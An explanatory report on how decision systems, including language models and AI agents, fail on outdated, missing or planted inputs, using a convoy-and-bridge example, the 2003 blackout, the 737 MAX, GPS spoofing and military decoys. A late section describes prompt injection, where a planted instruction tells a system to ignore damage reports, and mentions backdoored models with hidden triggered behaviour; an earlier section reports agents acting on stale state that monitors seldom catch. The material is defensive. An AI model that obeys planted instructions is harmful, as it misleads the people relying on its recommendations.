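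Putting a newer document beside an outdated one does not reliably prevent wrong answers. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia to build a set of 96,124 questions with current and outdated answers, and tested models on 10,000 of them. Every passage carried its last modification date, and the prompt included an instruction to prefer the most current information. With one correct passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B gave a correct answer 93.0% of the time and a wrong or misleading one 4.3% of the time. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, correct answers fell to 81.1% and wrong or misleading ones rose to 14.1%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers fell from 89.4% to 66.9%. These are 2024 models, but the GPT-5.5 result gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

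Favouring recent documents has drawbacks. Ouyang and colleagues adjusted their search engine to favour recent pages, which lowered the chance of an outdated document among the top five results from 88% to 50%. It also lowered the chance of finding a correct one from 87% to 70%, presumably because much correct information is old. Ahmed and colleagues found that a ranking method combining relevance and recency reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but could favour outdated documents when they were not.

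### Answers from training data

A model that answers without any documents also relies on an old input, its training data, and the answer has no observation time. The model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data, gives only a minimum age, like the time a report arrived, though users often treat it as the observation time. The model can still answer with older facts. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on the latest answer to 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, and counted any answer still true at the cutoff as current. Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, gave the current answer to 4% of prompts and a real but older one to 81%. Models with further training refused 54% of the prompts.

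A model may not give its correct training cutoff when asked. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models may state a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from long after their training ended. It also describes a model that gave health advice based on outdated, less protective thresholds, with no sign of doubt. A search function does not always solve this, because the model may not recognize that a question depends on the date.

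Models show the same weakness with medical knowledge. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) drew 16,501 questions from systematic reviews, including 512 whose answers had changed over time, and found that all eight models it tested had memorised outdated information. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on what earlier versions of guidelines had recommended, and their accuracy was only 25 to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. A model that cannot match advice to its year is poorly suited to detecting when its own advice is out of date.

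A model's low confidence is not a usable warning that an answer is outdated, either. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,511 questions about posts and ownership that change hands, such as heads of government and football coaches. The researchers scored each detection method by how often it ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on signs of correctness scored 0.49 to 0.57. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.83 to 0.95. A model cannot contain news from after its training, so the classifier presumably detects which facts were likely to have changed by the year in the question. Users of commercial systems do not have access to the internal activations the classifier needs, but they can ask for a dated source and treat an undated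 answer as at least as old as the developer's published training cutoff.

### Agents that check and then act

An *agent* is a language-model system that carries out actions, such as booking an appointment, as well as answering questions. It can read a correct, current value and still act wrongly if the value changes before the agent acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) defines a stale action as one that was valid on the screen the agent saw but that the agent applied after the screen changed.

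*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI agent handles outdated information in a simulated clinic. The agent had to read emails, a calendar and a booking portal, then book a compatible session. After the portal had displayed a session's location, the researchers changed that location in the database without announcing the change. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks. It succeeded in 2 when the confirmation page included a reminder to check and a link to the original record, and in 15 when the page also displayed the current location.

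The reminder failed even though the correct value was one click away, which suggests that interfaces need to do more than tell users or agents to "verify before proceeding". But on another task, approving insurance claims after the policy's limit had changed, the same model rechecked the policy without help and got all 10 right. The instructions for that task referred explicitly to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may explain the difference, although the tasks differed in other ways too. When the page displayed the current policy again, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 1 correct approval in 10 to 9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 to 5. The samples are small and the workplace was artificial, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

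Gemini's five remaining failures show that displaying the current value is not always enough. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that an agent that acted without reasoning first could choose an unsafe command even with the correct state of a file in its prompt. On *STALE*, the benchmark of outdated memories, the best model reached 55.2% accuracy. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes agents that kept trying a blocked route with nearly the same commands instead of checking what had changed.

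Some web pages change in the few seconds an agent spends planning. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an advertisement on the Forbes homepage that loads late and covers the spot the agent has already decided to click. They found such errors widespread across ten open-source browser agents. Their remedy records changes to the page during planning, checks them immediately before the click, and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the gap between the last check of the page and the click from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

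Combining the check and the action into one operation further shortens the time in which an input can change between them. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) judged that 56 of 66 ordinary agent tasks in banking, travel and office work had a gap in which a change could do harm. Merging the two steps cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in their test. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned.

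A database can lock a record so that nothing else changes it while an agent reads and updates it. Nobody can keep a bridge from changing while the convoy crosses, so the closest equivalent is a scout who stays within sight of the river and keeps reporting until the last vehicle is across.

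## How to check what the sensors missed

With an age limit, the convoy leader knows how long to rely on a reading. After the drone over the bridge crashes at noon, the planning system will get no newer readings, but it still has to fill in the bridge's field on the map.

### Four ways to fill a gap

The simplest method is to carry the last value forward, so the map keeps showing "open". This works well for things that rarely change, such as the bridge's location.

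A system can instead predict the present value from the last reading and a model of how things change. For the convoy, this gives a 66% chance that the bridge will be standing at 15:50. If the screen shows only "open" instead of the probability, the prediction is no more useful to the leader than the old reading.

Another option is to use a different source, such as a satellite image or a farmer with a phone. It may not provide quite the same information. For example, a farmer can see that a bridge is there, but perhaps not that a shell has cracked one of its supports.

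Finally, the system can report "unknown". This is the most accurate answer, but the software still has to rank the routes. It may treat "unknown" as closed, which always sends the convoy on the long route, or as open, in which case the label has no effect on the ranking. The leader should find out which rule the software uses.

| Method | Poor display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the last value forward | Bridge open | Last seen open at 11:40, no readings since noon |
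| Predict | Bridge open | 66% chance of standing at 15:50, estimated from the 11:40 sighting |
| Substitute another source | Bridge open | Farmer by phone: open at 14:50. Drone lost |
| Report "unknown" | Short route, no comment | Bridge status unknown. Short route is faster only if the bridge stands |

Three of the poor displays are identical, so the leader has to ask whether someone measured the value or the software filled it in. The system could also combine the methods by showing a prediction until 16:31, when the 11:40 sighting reaches its age limit, and "unknown" after that.

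### Predicting where a vehicle is

Prediction is harder for something that moves. Suppose an ambulance is driving east across open desert at 40 km/h when its tracker fails at 14:00. Its velocity may differ from that estimate by up to 5 km/h in any direction. To estimate where it is at 16:00:

1. Start from the last known position, at 14:00.
2. Move that point 40 km east for each hour that has passed, which puts the ambulance 80 km further east.
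3. Multiply the uncertainty in velocity by the time: 5 km/h × 2 hours = 10 km.
4. Draw a circle of that radius around the predicted point. Its area is π × 10², or about 314 km².

After *t* hours the radius is 5*t* km, and the area to search is

π(5*t*)² ≈ 79*t*² km²

The area is 79 km² after one hour and 707 km² after three. If the ambulance has to stay on a road, the crew only needs to search a stretch 10*t* km long, which grows in proportion to time rather than to the square of time.

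A late start can therefore make a search hopeless. A drone that covers 400 km² an hour, starting one hour after the tracker fails, catches up with the growing circle in about 22 minutes. If it starts more than about 1 hour and 16 minutes after the failure, it can never catch up because the circle grows too fast. These figures are optimistic, because the ambulance could drive into an area that the drone has already searched.

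If "5 km/h" is a standard deviation in each direction rather than a maximum, the circle has only a 39% chance of containing the ambulance, and its radius would have to be about 2.4 times as large for a 95% chance. If the error changes at random every hour instead of staying the same, some of it cancels out, and the uncertainty after four hours is 10 km rather than 20.

The bigger danger is that the ambulance does something the model leaves out. If it broke down at 14:05, the prediction for 16:00 is wrong by about 77 km, and the ambulance is far outside the circle. A predicted dot that moves east across a map at 40 km/h looks even more like a live reading than a frozen dot does. A widening circle labelled "last contact 14:00" would be much harder to mistake for a live reading.

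### Two experiments with missing and degraded readings

In the robot study by Anand and colleagues, prediction clearly beat carrying the last reading forward. The fastest sensors refreshed at every step, others every 5 steps, and the slowest, which measured the body's speed and rotation, every 10 on average. To test whether the predictions were also good enough to act on, the researchers put the trained models into a planner that chose the robots' movements. They compared its scores with those of the same planner using the true dynamics and fresh readings from every sensor.

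The best score was 409 against 440 for a four-legged robot, but only 168 against 936 and 216 against 769 for the other two. A prediction can be much better than a frozen value and still be a poor basis for action. The researchers attribute most of the shortfall to errors in what the models had learned about how the robots move.

They also found an exception to the rule that knowing when the next reading is due does not improve predictions. In one simulated system, a new command took effect only when a particular sensor refreshed. The researchers compared two runs that were identical until step 37, when the sensor refreshed in one run. In the other, it refreshed at step 44. The true velocities then differed by up to 9.14 units. A model given the refresh times predicted a difference of 7.31, and one given only the ages of the readings predicted 3.02. For the convoy, a comparable case would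 be a guard who changes the crossing rules only when the hourly radio bulletin arrives. The study used only numerical readings from simulations, without images or communication delays.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) degraded the camera images of a simulated robot that had to move a drawer. The robot's planner, DINO-WM, converts recent images into an internal representation, predicts how different actions would change it, and chooses the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot attempted the same 50 tasks with clean images and under each of ten degradations. Five changed how the images looked: low light, overexposure, motion blur, a blocked patch, and water drops on the lens. The other five affected their timing. The researchers dropped 40% of new frames at random, replaced an older frame or the newest one with the frame before it, or delayed all the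 images by 5 or 10 steps.

The researchers measured how much each fault changed the planner's representation, how much of that change remained in the prediction, and whether the planner still ranked the same plan first. For the last measure, they took the plan ranked first out of 300 with clean images and recorded its rank with degraded ones.

| Degradation | Share of the change left in the prediction | Median rank of the plan that was best with clean images |
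|---|---|---|
| Low light | 0.054 | 1 |
| Overexposure | 0.083 | 1 |
| Water drops | 0.097 | 2 |
| Random frame loss | 0.045 | 1 |
| Older frame replaced | 0.037 | 1 |
| Newest frame replaced | 0.571 | 19 |
| 5-step delay | 0.326 | 32 |
| 10-step delay | 0.705 | 89.5 |

Replacing an older frame changed the representation almost as much as replacing the newest one, but only replacing the newest had a large effect on the plan. Replacing an older frame still changed which plan ranked first in 22 of the 50 tasks. In a separate test with delayed images, restoring only the newest image brought the planner's choice closer to the original in 7 of 10 cases. This suggests that if the convoy can recover only one missing report, it should recover the latest.

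The effect on success was less clear, because with only 50 tasks the researchers could not distinguish the effect of any of the ten degradations from chance. The robot succeeded in 60% of tasks with clean images, 52% in low light, 50% with overexposure and 66% with either delay. The visual faults turned success into failure in 32 of 150 cases, compared with 4 of 150 for the timing faults. Perhaps late images did little damage because a drawer stays where it is until the robot moves it, in which case late images of a moving vehicle would probably do more damage.

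Lee and Zhang then tried three of the degradations on a task with a movable cube, using DINO-WM and a second model, LeWM. For each model, they included only cases it could solve with clean images. In low light, DINO-WM succeeded in 8 of 17 cases and LeWM in 2 of 15, so a result for one model may not apply to another. With a 10-step delay, LeWM succeeded in 12 of 15, but its planner used delayed images in only five of those 15 cases, and it succeeded in two of the five. All the faults were artificial, and both tasks were simulated.

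### When "nothing detected" means "nothing there"

A missing reading leaves a gap that someone may notice, but when a working sensor cannot detect something, its record looks normal because it usually reports nothing.

Suppose the convoy's screen reads "no drones detected". Let *P* be the chance that an attack drone is approaching, as estimated before anyone looks at the screen, and let *d* be the chance that the sensor would detect it. If the sensor gives no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a drone after silence:

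*P*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)]

With an invented starting chance of 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the sensor would detect the drone | Chance of a drone after silence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% |

The screen shows the same words in every row, but in the last row the leader learns nothing from them.

Several silent scans are stronger evidence than one only if each scan has a fresh chance of detecting the drone. If each has an independent 50% chance, five silent scans lower the probability that a drone is present from 10% to about 0.3%. But "50%" may mean that the sensor always detects half of all drone types and never detects the others. In that case, the first silent scan lowers the probability to 5.3%, and further silent scans don't change it. Leaders should therefore ask what kinds of object the sensor misses as well as how often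 it misses.

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, US soldiers at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, sheltered in bunkers from 7 a.m. until about 9:38, when the port's loudspeaker announced that it was safe to come out. They took off their helmets and other protective gear. About 20 minutes later, a drone came through the roof of the command post and killed six of them. The Army's investigation found that neither radar nor other defences had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Straits Times. None of the press accounts of the investigation mentions a role for AI.

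They also do not explain why someone gave the all-clear. If the reason was an empty radar screen, the all-clear's reliability depended on how well the radar could detect this kind of drone at this port. A US official told the Associated Press that a jet-powered Shahed had evaded the defences, in a story carried by WSOC-TV. The Associated Press had already reported that the port's only US air support was a Patriot system that was near another base and poorly equipped to shoot down Iranian drones.

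The Army report says that US bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones, and CBS News quotes the report's finding that allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian attacks. Both statements could be true and still reveal little about the danger at Port Shuaiba, because a high interception rate across many sites and weapons does not give the chance of detecting one type of drone at one port.

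The likelihood of an attack, before considering any sensor readings, was also in dispute. Soldiers told CBS News that they had seen intelligence placing the port on an Iranian target list. The Army report describes the port's commercial use as a deterrent to attack. If the soldiers were right, the empty screen should have reassured people less. Announcing "No missiles detected; drones may not be visible here" would have been more useful than "all clear".

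### The alarms that stopped in 2003

The blackout that hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003 started in Ohio, where operators at the power company FirstEnergy relied on software alarms to warn them of failed lines and dangerous voltages. The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, found that the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The software had no way to warn operators that it had failed, so they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was fine.

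The computers were still collecting correct data from the grid, and operators could have checked it by hand if they had known the alarm software had stalled. At 14:41 the main server failed and its programs, including the alarm software, moved to a backup, which failed at 14:54. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and the inquiry found no sign that anyone noticed.

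Outside reports conflicted with the lack of alarms in FirstEnergy's control room. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a line that had briefly tripped, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not ask the control room whether any were coming through. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines touched trees and failed. The operators did not tell the computer staff that the alarms were not working until 15:42.

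A simple calculation can show when a lack of alarms suggests that the system has failed. In an invented example, alarms normally arrive at random, one every five minutes on average. A working system would then stay silent for 30 minutes only about 0.25% of the time. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system had failed, 30 minutes of silence raises it to about 29%, and 45 minutes raises it to 89%. An operator who knows the usual alarm rate can do the same calculation. Where alarms are rare, the system can send a routine "still working" message every minute.

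An outdated input caused a more visible failure at MISO, the regional coordinator. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to work out its current condition. A line in southern Ohio had tripped at 14:02, but the model still listed it as in service. The measured power flows did not fit the model, so the program could not produce a valid result. This was a useful warning, but it did not show which input was wrong. A MISO operator wrongly said that the line was working, and engineers kept trying to solve the model with the wrong status until about 15:29, when someone called another coordinator to check and found the error.

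In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the North American grid's reliability organisation, objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". It attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do. That is fair, since FirstEnergy could have installed a warning for alarm failure, and its staff could have followed up the calls.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

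A failed sensor may also keep sending readings that are badly wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, but it used only one of the sensors on each flight.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019. On both flights, the false reading activated MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

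A second sensor reading was available the whole time. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but a gap of 20° shows that at least one is. After the accidents, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree. In effect, the system now treats a disagreement as "unknown" and does nothing. This is sensible because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. If a function is essential, it needs a third sensor or some other fallback.

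### How far a stronger model helps

Even the most capable model cannot detect that the bridge has fallen if nothing in its inputs reflects it. Information theory states this as the *data-processing inequality*:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *X* is the true state of the bridge, *Y* is all the information available to the system, including what it learned in training, and *Z* is its output. *I* measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Processing can lose information about the bridge but cannot add any.

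Most systems are well short of this limit, however, so a better model can still help a great deal. Suppose the convoy's system also receives data from trackers on local lorries, and at 15:20 one of them turns round at the river. Drivers turn back there 5% of the time when the bridge is open and 90% of the time when it is down. By Bayes' rule, the lorry's turn lowers the probability that the bridge is standing at 15:20 from 69% to 11%, and it is still about 11% at 15:50. The expected time by the short route rises to 78 minutes, compared with 45 by the long one. A stronger system could make this inference without any new sensor, whereas a simple one would ignore the lorry.

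A stronger model can also request new observations. It could identify the bridge as the one uncertain input that would change the route and request a scout there, instead of a check of all 200 roads. This avoids the limit because a new observation adds to *Y*. But a capable model will not always make such a request, as Claude Opus 5's failures in the simulated clinic showed.

Better predictions may also make gaps harder to see. When a system fills in missing values smoothly and usually gets them right, users have less reason to wonder which values came from a sensor. Labeling values as "estimated" therefore matters more as the model improves.

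### Testing by removing inputs

The most direct way to learn how a system handles missing inputs is to remove some on purpose, in an exercise or with recorded data rather than during a live operation. For the convoy, this takes three runs with the same roads and time of day. The bridge is listed as "open" in the first run and "destroyed" in the second, and it has no reading in the third.

If the system recommends the short route whether the bridge's status is open, "destroyed" or missing, it may not be using the status at all. If it switches to the long route only when the status is "destroyed", it probably carries the old value forward or treats a missing status as open. That may be acceptable while the last sighting is recent, as long as the screen shows that the current status is missing. If the recommendation stays the same and no warning appears, the leader has found a serious fault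 before it could strand anyone.

Testers should also try a frozen reading and a wrong one, since both are harder to spot than a blank field. They should create the fault at its source. When Boeing tested the risk of MCAS activating by mistake, it moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator as MCAS would have done, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could set off MCAS. The NTSB points out that the test pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of a bad sensor, including a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the real flights, the crews had to deal with all of these at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

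An alarm test should check that the warning reaches a person. FirstEnergy's diagnostics confirmed that the programs were running, but sending one test alarm to the control room would have shown that the alarms weren't working.

Lee and Zhang's results suggest two further precautions. Testers need to check that the system actually used the missing or delayed input. If it didn't, as in most of LeWM's runs with delayed images, a success doesn't show that the system can handle the fault. They also need to check the plan as well as the outcome, since a robot can still succeed after a fault has changed its choice of action. Small tests still leave a lot of doubt. A system that gives the right warning in all 30 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 10%.

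The equivalent test for sensors that watch for threats is to send something they should detect. A base could fly a harmless drone, similar in size and speed to a real threat, towards itself along several likely routes. If the radar detects it on 2 of 20 flights, *d* is roughly 10%, and an empty screen is almost no evidence that it is safe to leave the bunker.

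## How to check whether an input was planted

A crashed drone or a dead radio link can mislead the convoy's leader by accident, but someone who plants a report has thought about what the leader will believe and which checks the leader will make.

### How deception differs from failure

A broken sensor often produces obvious errors, such as a frozen number or a reading 59° from its neighbour's, because nothing keeps its values plausible. Someone trying to deceive the system chooses a plausible value. The armed group that wants the convoy at the river would send its "open" report at a sensible hour and keep the rest of the message unremarkable.

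A deceiver chooses which channel to use. If headquarters checks drone reports against satellite images but trusts phone calls without checking them, the false report will probably come by phone. A source's accuracy in ordinary use is a poor guide to whether a report was planted, because a record such as 95 correct reports out of the last 100 makes the source attractive to a deceiver.

Deception can make several sources agree on the same wrong information, whereas separate devices rarely fail in the same way at the same time. Many systems on an airliner use satellite navigation, and Hunt (2026) explains in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that one false signal can spread to the clocks and the weather radar. A pilot who compares two of these systems may find no conflict, because both depend on that signal.

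### What one more report is worth

Suppose the last sighting of the bridge will be six hours old when the convoy arrives. The chance that the bridge stands is 0.55, and the long route is about four minutes faster on average. Then an "open" message arrives on the phone line that a local observer uses. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores the time between the message and the convoy's arrival.

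If the observer is honest and right 95% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

0.55 × 0.95 ÷ (0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05) = 0.96

Let *q* be the chance that someone else controls the line and reports "open" whether or not the bridge is standing. The chance of an "open" message is 0.95(1 − *q*) + *q* if the bridge is standing and 0.05(1 − *q*) + *q* if it is down. These values replace 0.95 and 0.05 in the formula.

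| Chance that someone controls the line | Chance that the bridge stands | Expected time by the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 23 minutes |
| 20% | 0.83 | 31 minutes |
| 50% | 0.69 | 40 minutes |
| 100% | 0.55 | 49 minutes |

In the last row the message adds nothing, since it would have arrived either way.

Judged on travel time alone, the short route is better until *q* reaches about 74%. But anyone who plants such a report probably intends to attack the convoy at the river. With the earlier allowance for a stranded crew coming under fire, the short route is justified only if the bridge has at least a 91% chance of standing, and the highest acceptable *q* drops to just under 7%. A leader who suspects a planted report should therefore reconsider how bad a mistake would be, as well as how likely it is.

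A "destroyed" message on the same line would keep its full value as evidence. A deceiver who always reports "open" would never send it, so it lowers the chance that the bridge stands to 0.06 whether *q* is zero or 50%. News that hurts the suspected deceiver is more believable than news that helps, provided the leader has guessed the deceiver's aim correctly. If the ambush is on the long route, a "destroyed" message is the one to doubt, because it would send the leader that way.

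### When a second report adds little

Suppose *q* is 20% and another "open" report comes in. Its value depends on where it came from.

| The second "open" report | Chance that the bridge stands |
|---|---|
| A copy of the first, forwarded by another office | 0.83 |
| A fresh look by the same observer, on the same line | 0.85 |
| Another observer on a separate line, with its own 20% chance of control | 0.95 |

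The fresh look adds so little because the main doubt is now about who controls the line, and another message on that line cannot settle it. Ten "open" messages in a row would even lower the figure to 0.81. If the honest observer's mistakes are independent, they have a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten reports, whereas a person who always reports "open" would send ten in a row every time.

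One separate source that disagrees can outweigh all of them. If a tracker shows a local lorry turning back at the river, the chance falls from 0.83 to 0.21 at the rates used earlier. To prevent that drop, the armed group would have had to fake the lorry's track as well as the phone message.

### False positions at sea and in the air

Satellite navigation receivers work out their position from very weak radio signals. A stronger transmitter nearby can drown out these signals (*jamming*) or imitate them so that the receiver calculates a false position (*spoofing*). Armed forces jam and spoof mostly to protect themselves from drones and missiles, but this also disrupts ships and airliners that use the same signals.

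A ship also broadcasts its position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions, so its false position appears on other people's maps too.

The war with Iran produced the largest counts so far. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) gives figures from the shipping-data firms Windward and Lloyd's List Intelligence. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) cites the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues warnings to merchant ships. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (The National, 2026) quotes an expert's evidence to a British parliamentary hearing.

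| Period in 2026 | Interference around the Gulf | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | More than 1,100 ships | Windward |
| 28 February to 3 March | 1,735 events on 655 ships, typically lasting three to four hours | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
| 24 hours to 10 March | More than 600 events | JMIC |
| June | 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz | Expert at the hearing |

These figures do not form a trend. Windward found more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence found in four, so the firms must define interference differently. The June figure probably includes ships at anchor, since an October count found only 254 passages through the strait in a week. Changes within one series are more informative. Lloyd's List Intelligence recorded 350 incidents a day at the start of the war and 672 by 2 March.

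Hunt's article on cockpits cites an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day. According to IATA figures in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher. Some of the increase may come from pilots reporting more often, but the larger rise was in spoofing, which is harder to notice than jamming.

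The consequences of interference are hard to prove in individual cases. In June 2025 the tankers Adalynn and Front Eagle collided off the United Arab Emirates, and experts think interference was a factor. That September, jamming forced the pilots of a plane carrying the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to use paper maps as they landed in Bulgaria. It was unclear whether the jamming was deliberate.

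Pilots may see the aircraft's position jump miles from its route, or hear a warning to pull up when they are at a safe height. Some silence the ground-proximity alarm. Ron Hay, president of an international pilots' federation, told Hunt that he fears pilots will stop trusting safety systems. A false signal can therefore do harm even after the crew recognises it as false, because they may ignore the next real warning.

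False position data can make ships on a tracking map appear to move in perfect circles or sit at an airport. In March, ships near the Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler reports that the tracking platform MarineTraffic exposed these tracks as false by comparing them with the ships' reported headings. Headings come from a compass, which does not need satellites, so they could disagree with a false position. Radar satellites offer another independent check. Jacobs writes in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* that they can pick up traces of the interference itself.

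However, all of these signs come from crude interference, most of which was never meant to fool a ship's captain. Hunt cites a Royal Institute of Navigation report warning that spoofing can imitate a specific route, and that pirates and ships evading sanctions have used it. Analysts can count only the cases they recognise, so nobody knows how many careful attempts they miss.

Since 2025, Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has let users check whether anyone has tampered with the data they receive. This check can't restore a jammed position or stop a crew from broadcasting a false one, so ships also need another way to navigate, such as radar or visual bearings. Armies would find it harder to rely less on satellites. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the hearing that about 3,000 systems in a single army brigade depend on space.

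### Who counted the ships?

Sources that look separate can share one origin, as in the October count. *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British body that collects reports from merchant ships, listed 254 passages in the week to 14 October. Only 42 appeared in AIS data. The other 212 came from the United States, a party to the war, and UKMTO said it could not verify them. Admiral Cooper of Central Command put the number at about 400 for a seven-day period. An analyst who checked Cooper's figure against the British total would mostly be comparing one American figure with another.

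JMIC (2026) reported a similar discrepancy on 24 September. Tracking data showed single-digit traffic in each direction, while US data showed an average of about 30 passages a day.

The American figures could still be correct. Ships that broadcast their position face a greater risk of attack, so many captains have good reason to switch AIS off, and AIS data would then miss their ships. Only a source that depends on neither AIS nor the US military, such as radar images from a commercial satellite, could help to show whether the disagreement comes from missing AIS signals or from false American figures.

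### Decoys and camouflage

An analyst looking at another army's decoy sees a vehicle in a photograph, perhaps labeled "launcher" with a confidence score. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) write that Chinese forces learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's software misidentifies them. The forces also train their own people to notice when their machines are wrong.

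Enough decoys can make a good classifier unreliable. In a hypothetical example, software correctly labels 90% of real launchers and mistakes 20% of decoys for launchers. If there are 10 launchers and 90 decoys, it identifies 9 launchers and 18 decoys as launchers, so two-thirds of them are fake. With 10 decoys, only 2 of the 11 would be fake. The software's test score is the same in both cases, so an analyst can't use it to tell how many decoys there are.

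Using a different kind of sensor or observing for longer is better than running a second program on the same photograph. A second program helps little because it analyzes the same scene the deceiver prepared. Real launchers need crews and fuel, and they leave tracks when they move. But an object missing one of these signs could still be real, since crews also hide their activity.

Some deception aims to confuse rather than to create a particular false belief. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) suggest that an army could arrange decoys, radio traffic and real equipment so that neither people nor software can make sense of the data. The system should then report "unknown", but a commander under pressure may ask it for a best guess and treat the answer as a sighting.

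Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) discusses who is legally responsible when one side's AI-made deception leads the other to attack the wrong target. Such an attack may harm civilians.

### Text planted for a language model

The experiments described earlier showed that language models often accept a false text or a false date. Planted text can also contain instructions. A model receives both its task and its documents as text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as though its user had written it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. For example, a message to the convoy's system might include an instruction to ignore reports of damage. The leader would then see only a fluent summary that lists the bridge as open.

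A planted input sometimes leaves signs. The system may do something nobody requested, or make a claim that the leader cannot find in the document. The text the software extracted may also contain words that are invisible on the page.

Even without such signs, the leader can run the recommendation again after removing the suspicious document and everything else from the same origin, since any remaining copies of the message could keep the recommendation the same. If the route changes, the recommendation depends on the removed material, and someone should confirm its content through another channel before the convoy leaves.

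This test cannot find tampering that happened before the system went into use. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish false inputs during an operation from corrupted training data and from hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. They say researchers have seen these failures in experiments, but they do not describe a case from a real operation. If the model itself is compromised, its recommendation may be wrong even when every document is genuine. Comparing the recommendation with one from another supplier's system, or from a planner who works from the original reports, is more likely to reveal the tampering.

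### Three questions for the leader

For any input that could change the decision, the leader should ask who could have produced it, how hard that would have been, and which independent source would contradict it if it were false.

| Input | Who could fake it, and at what cost | Source that would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Phone report that the bridge is open | Anyone with access to the observer's line, for almost nothing | A scout, or trackers on local lorries |
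| Position from satellite navigation | Anyone with a suitable transmitter in range | Radar or a visual bearing on a known landmark |
| Ship's AIS track | The ship's own crew, or someone spoofing its receiver | A radar satellite image |
| Vehicle in a photograph | An army with decoys, at the price of building and moving them | Heat, radio traffic or repeated images |
| Document in a language model's collection | Anyone who can edit the page or send a file | The publisher's original |

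Estimates of how hard an input is to fake go out of date. A convincing photograph of an intact bridge once took skill to fake, but image generators have made it easy. The leader can make faking harder again by calling the observer back on a number already on file and asking for a live view of the bridge from an angle the leader chooses. This would expose most impostors, but it would not help if someone is forcing the real observer to lie, so the question about an independent source matters most.

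If no source could disagree, the leader has to judge whether *q* could plausibly reach the value that changes the decision, which here is 74% or 7%.

### Whether AI favours the finder or the hider

Software that continuously compared readings from every sensor might expose planted inputs without anyone having to ask these questions. Strategists have argued about this for decades, usually by debating whether concealed forces can survive.

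The belief that sensors would defeat attempts to hide grew after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Lin (2025) recalls this in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), and lists analysts who now expect AI to make mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable.

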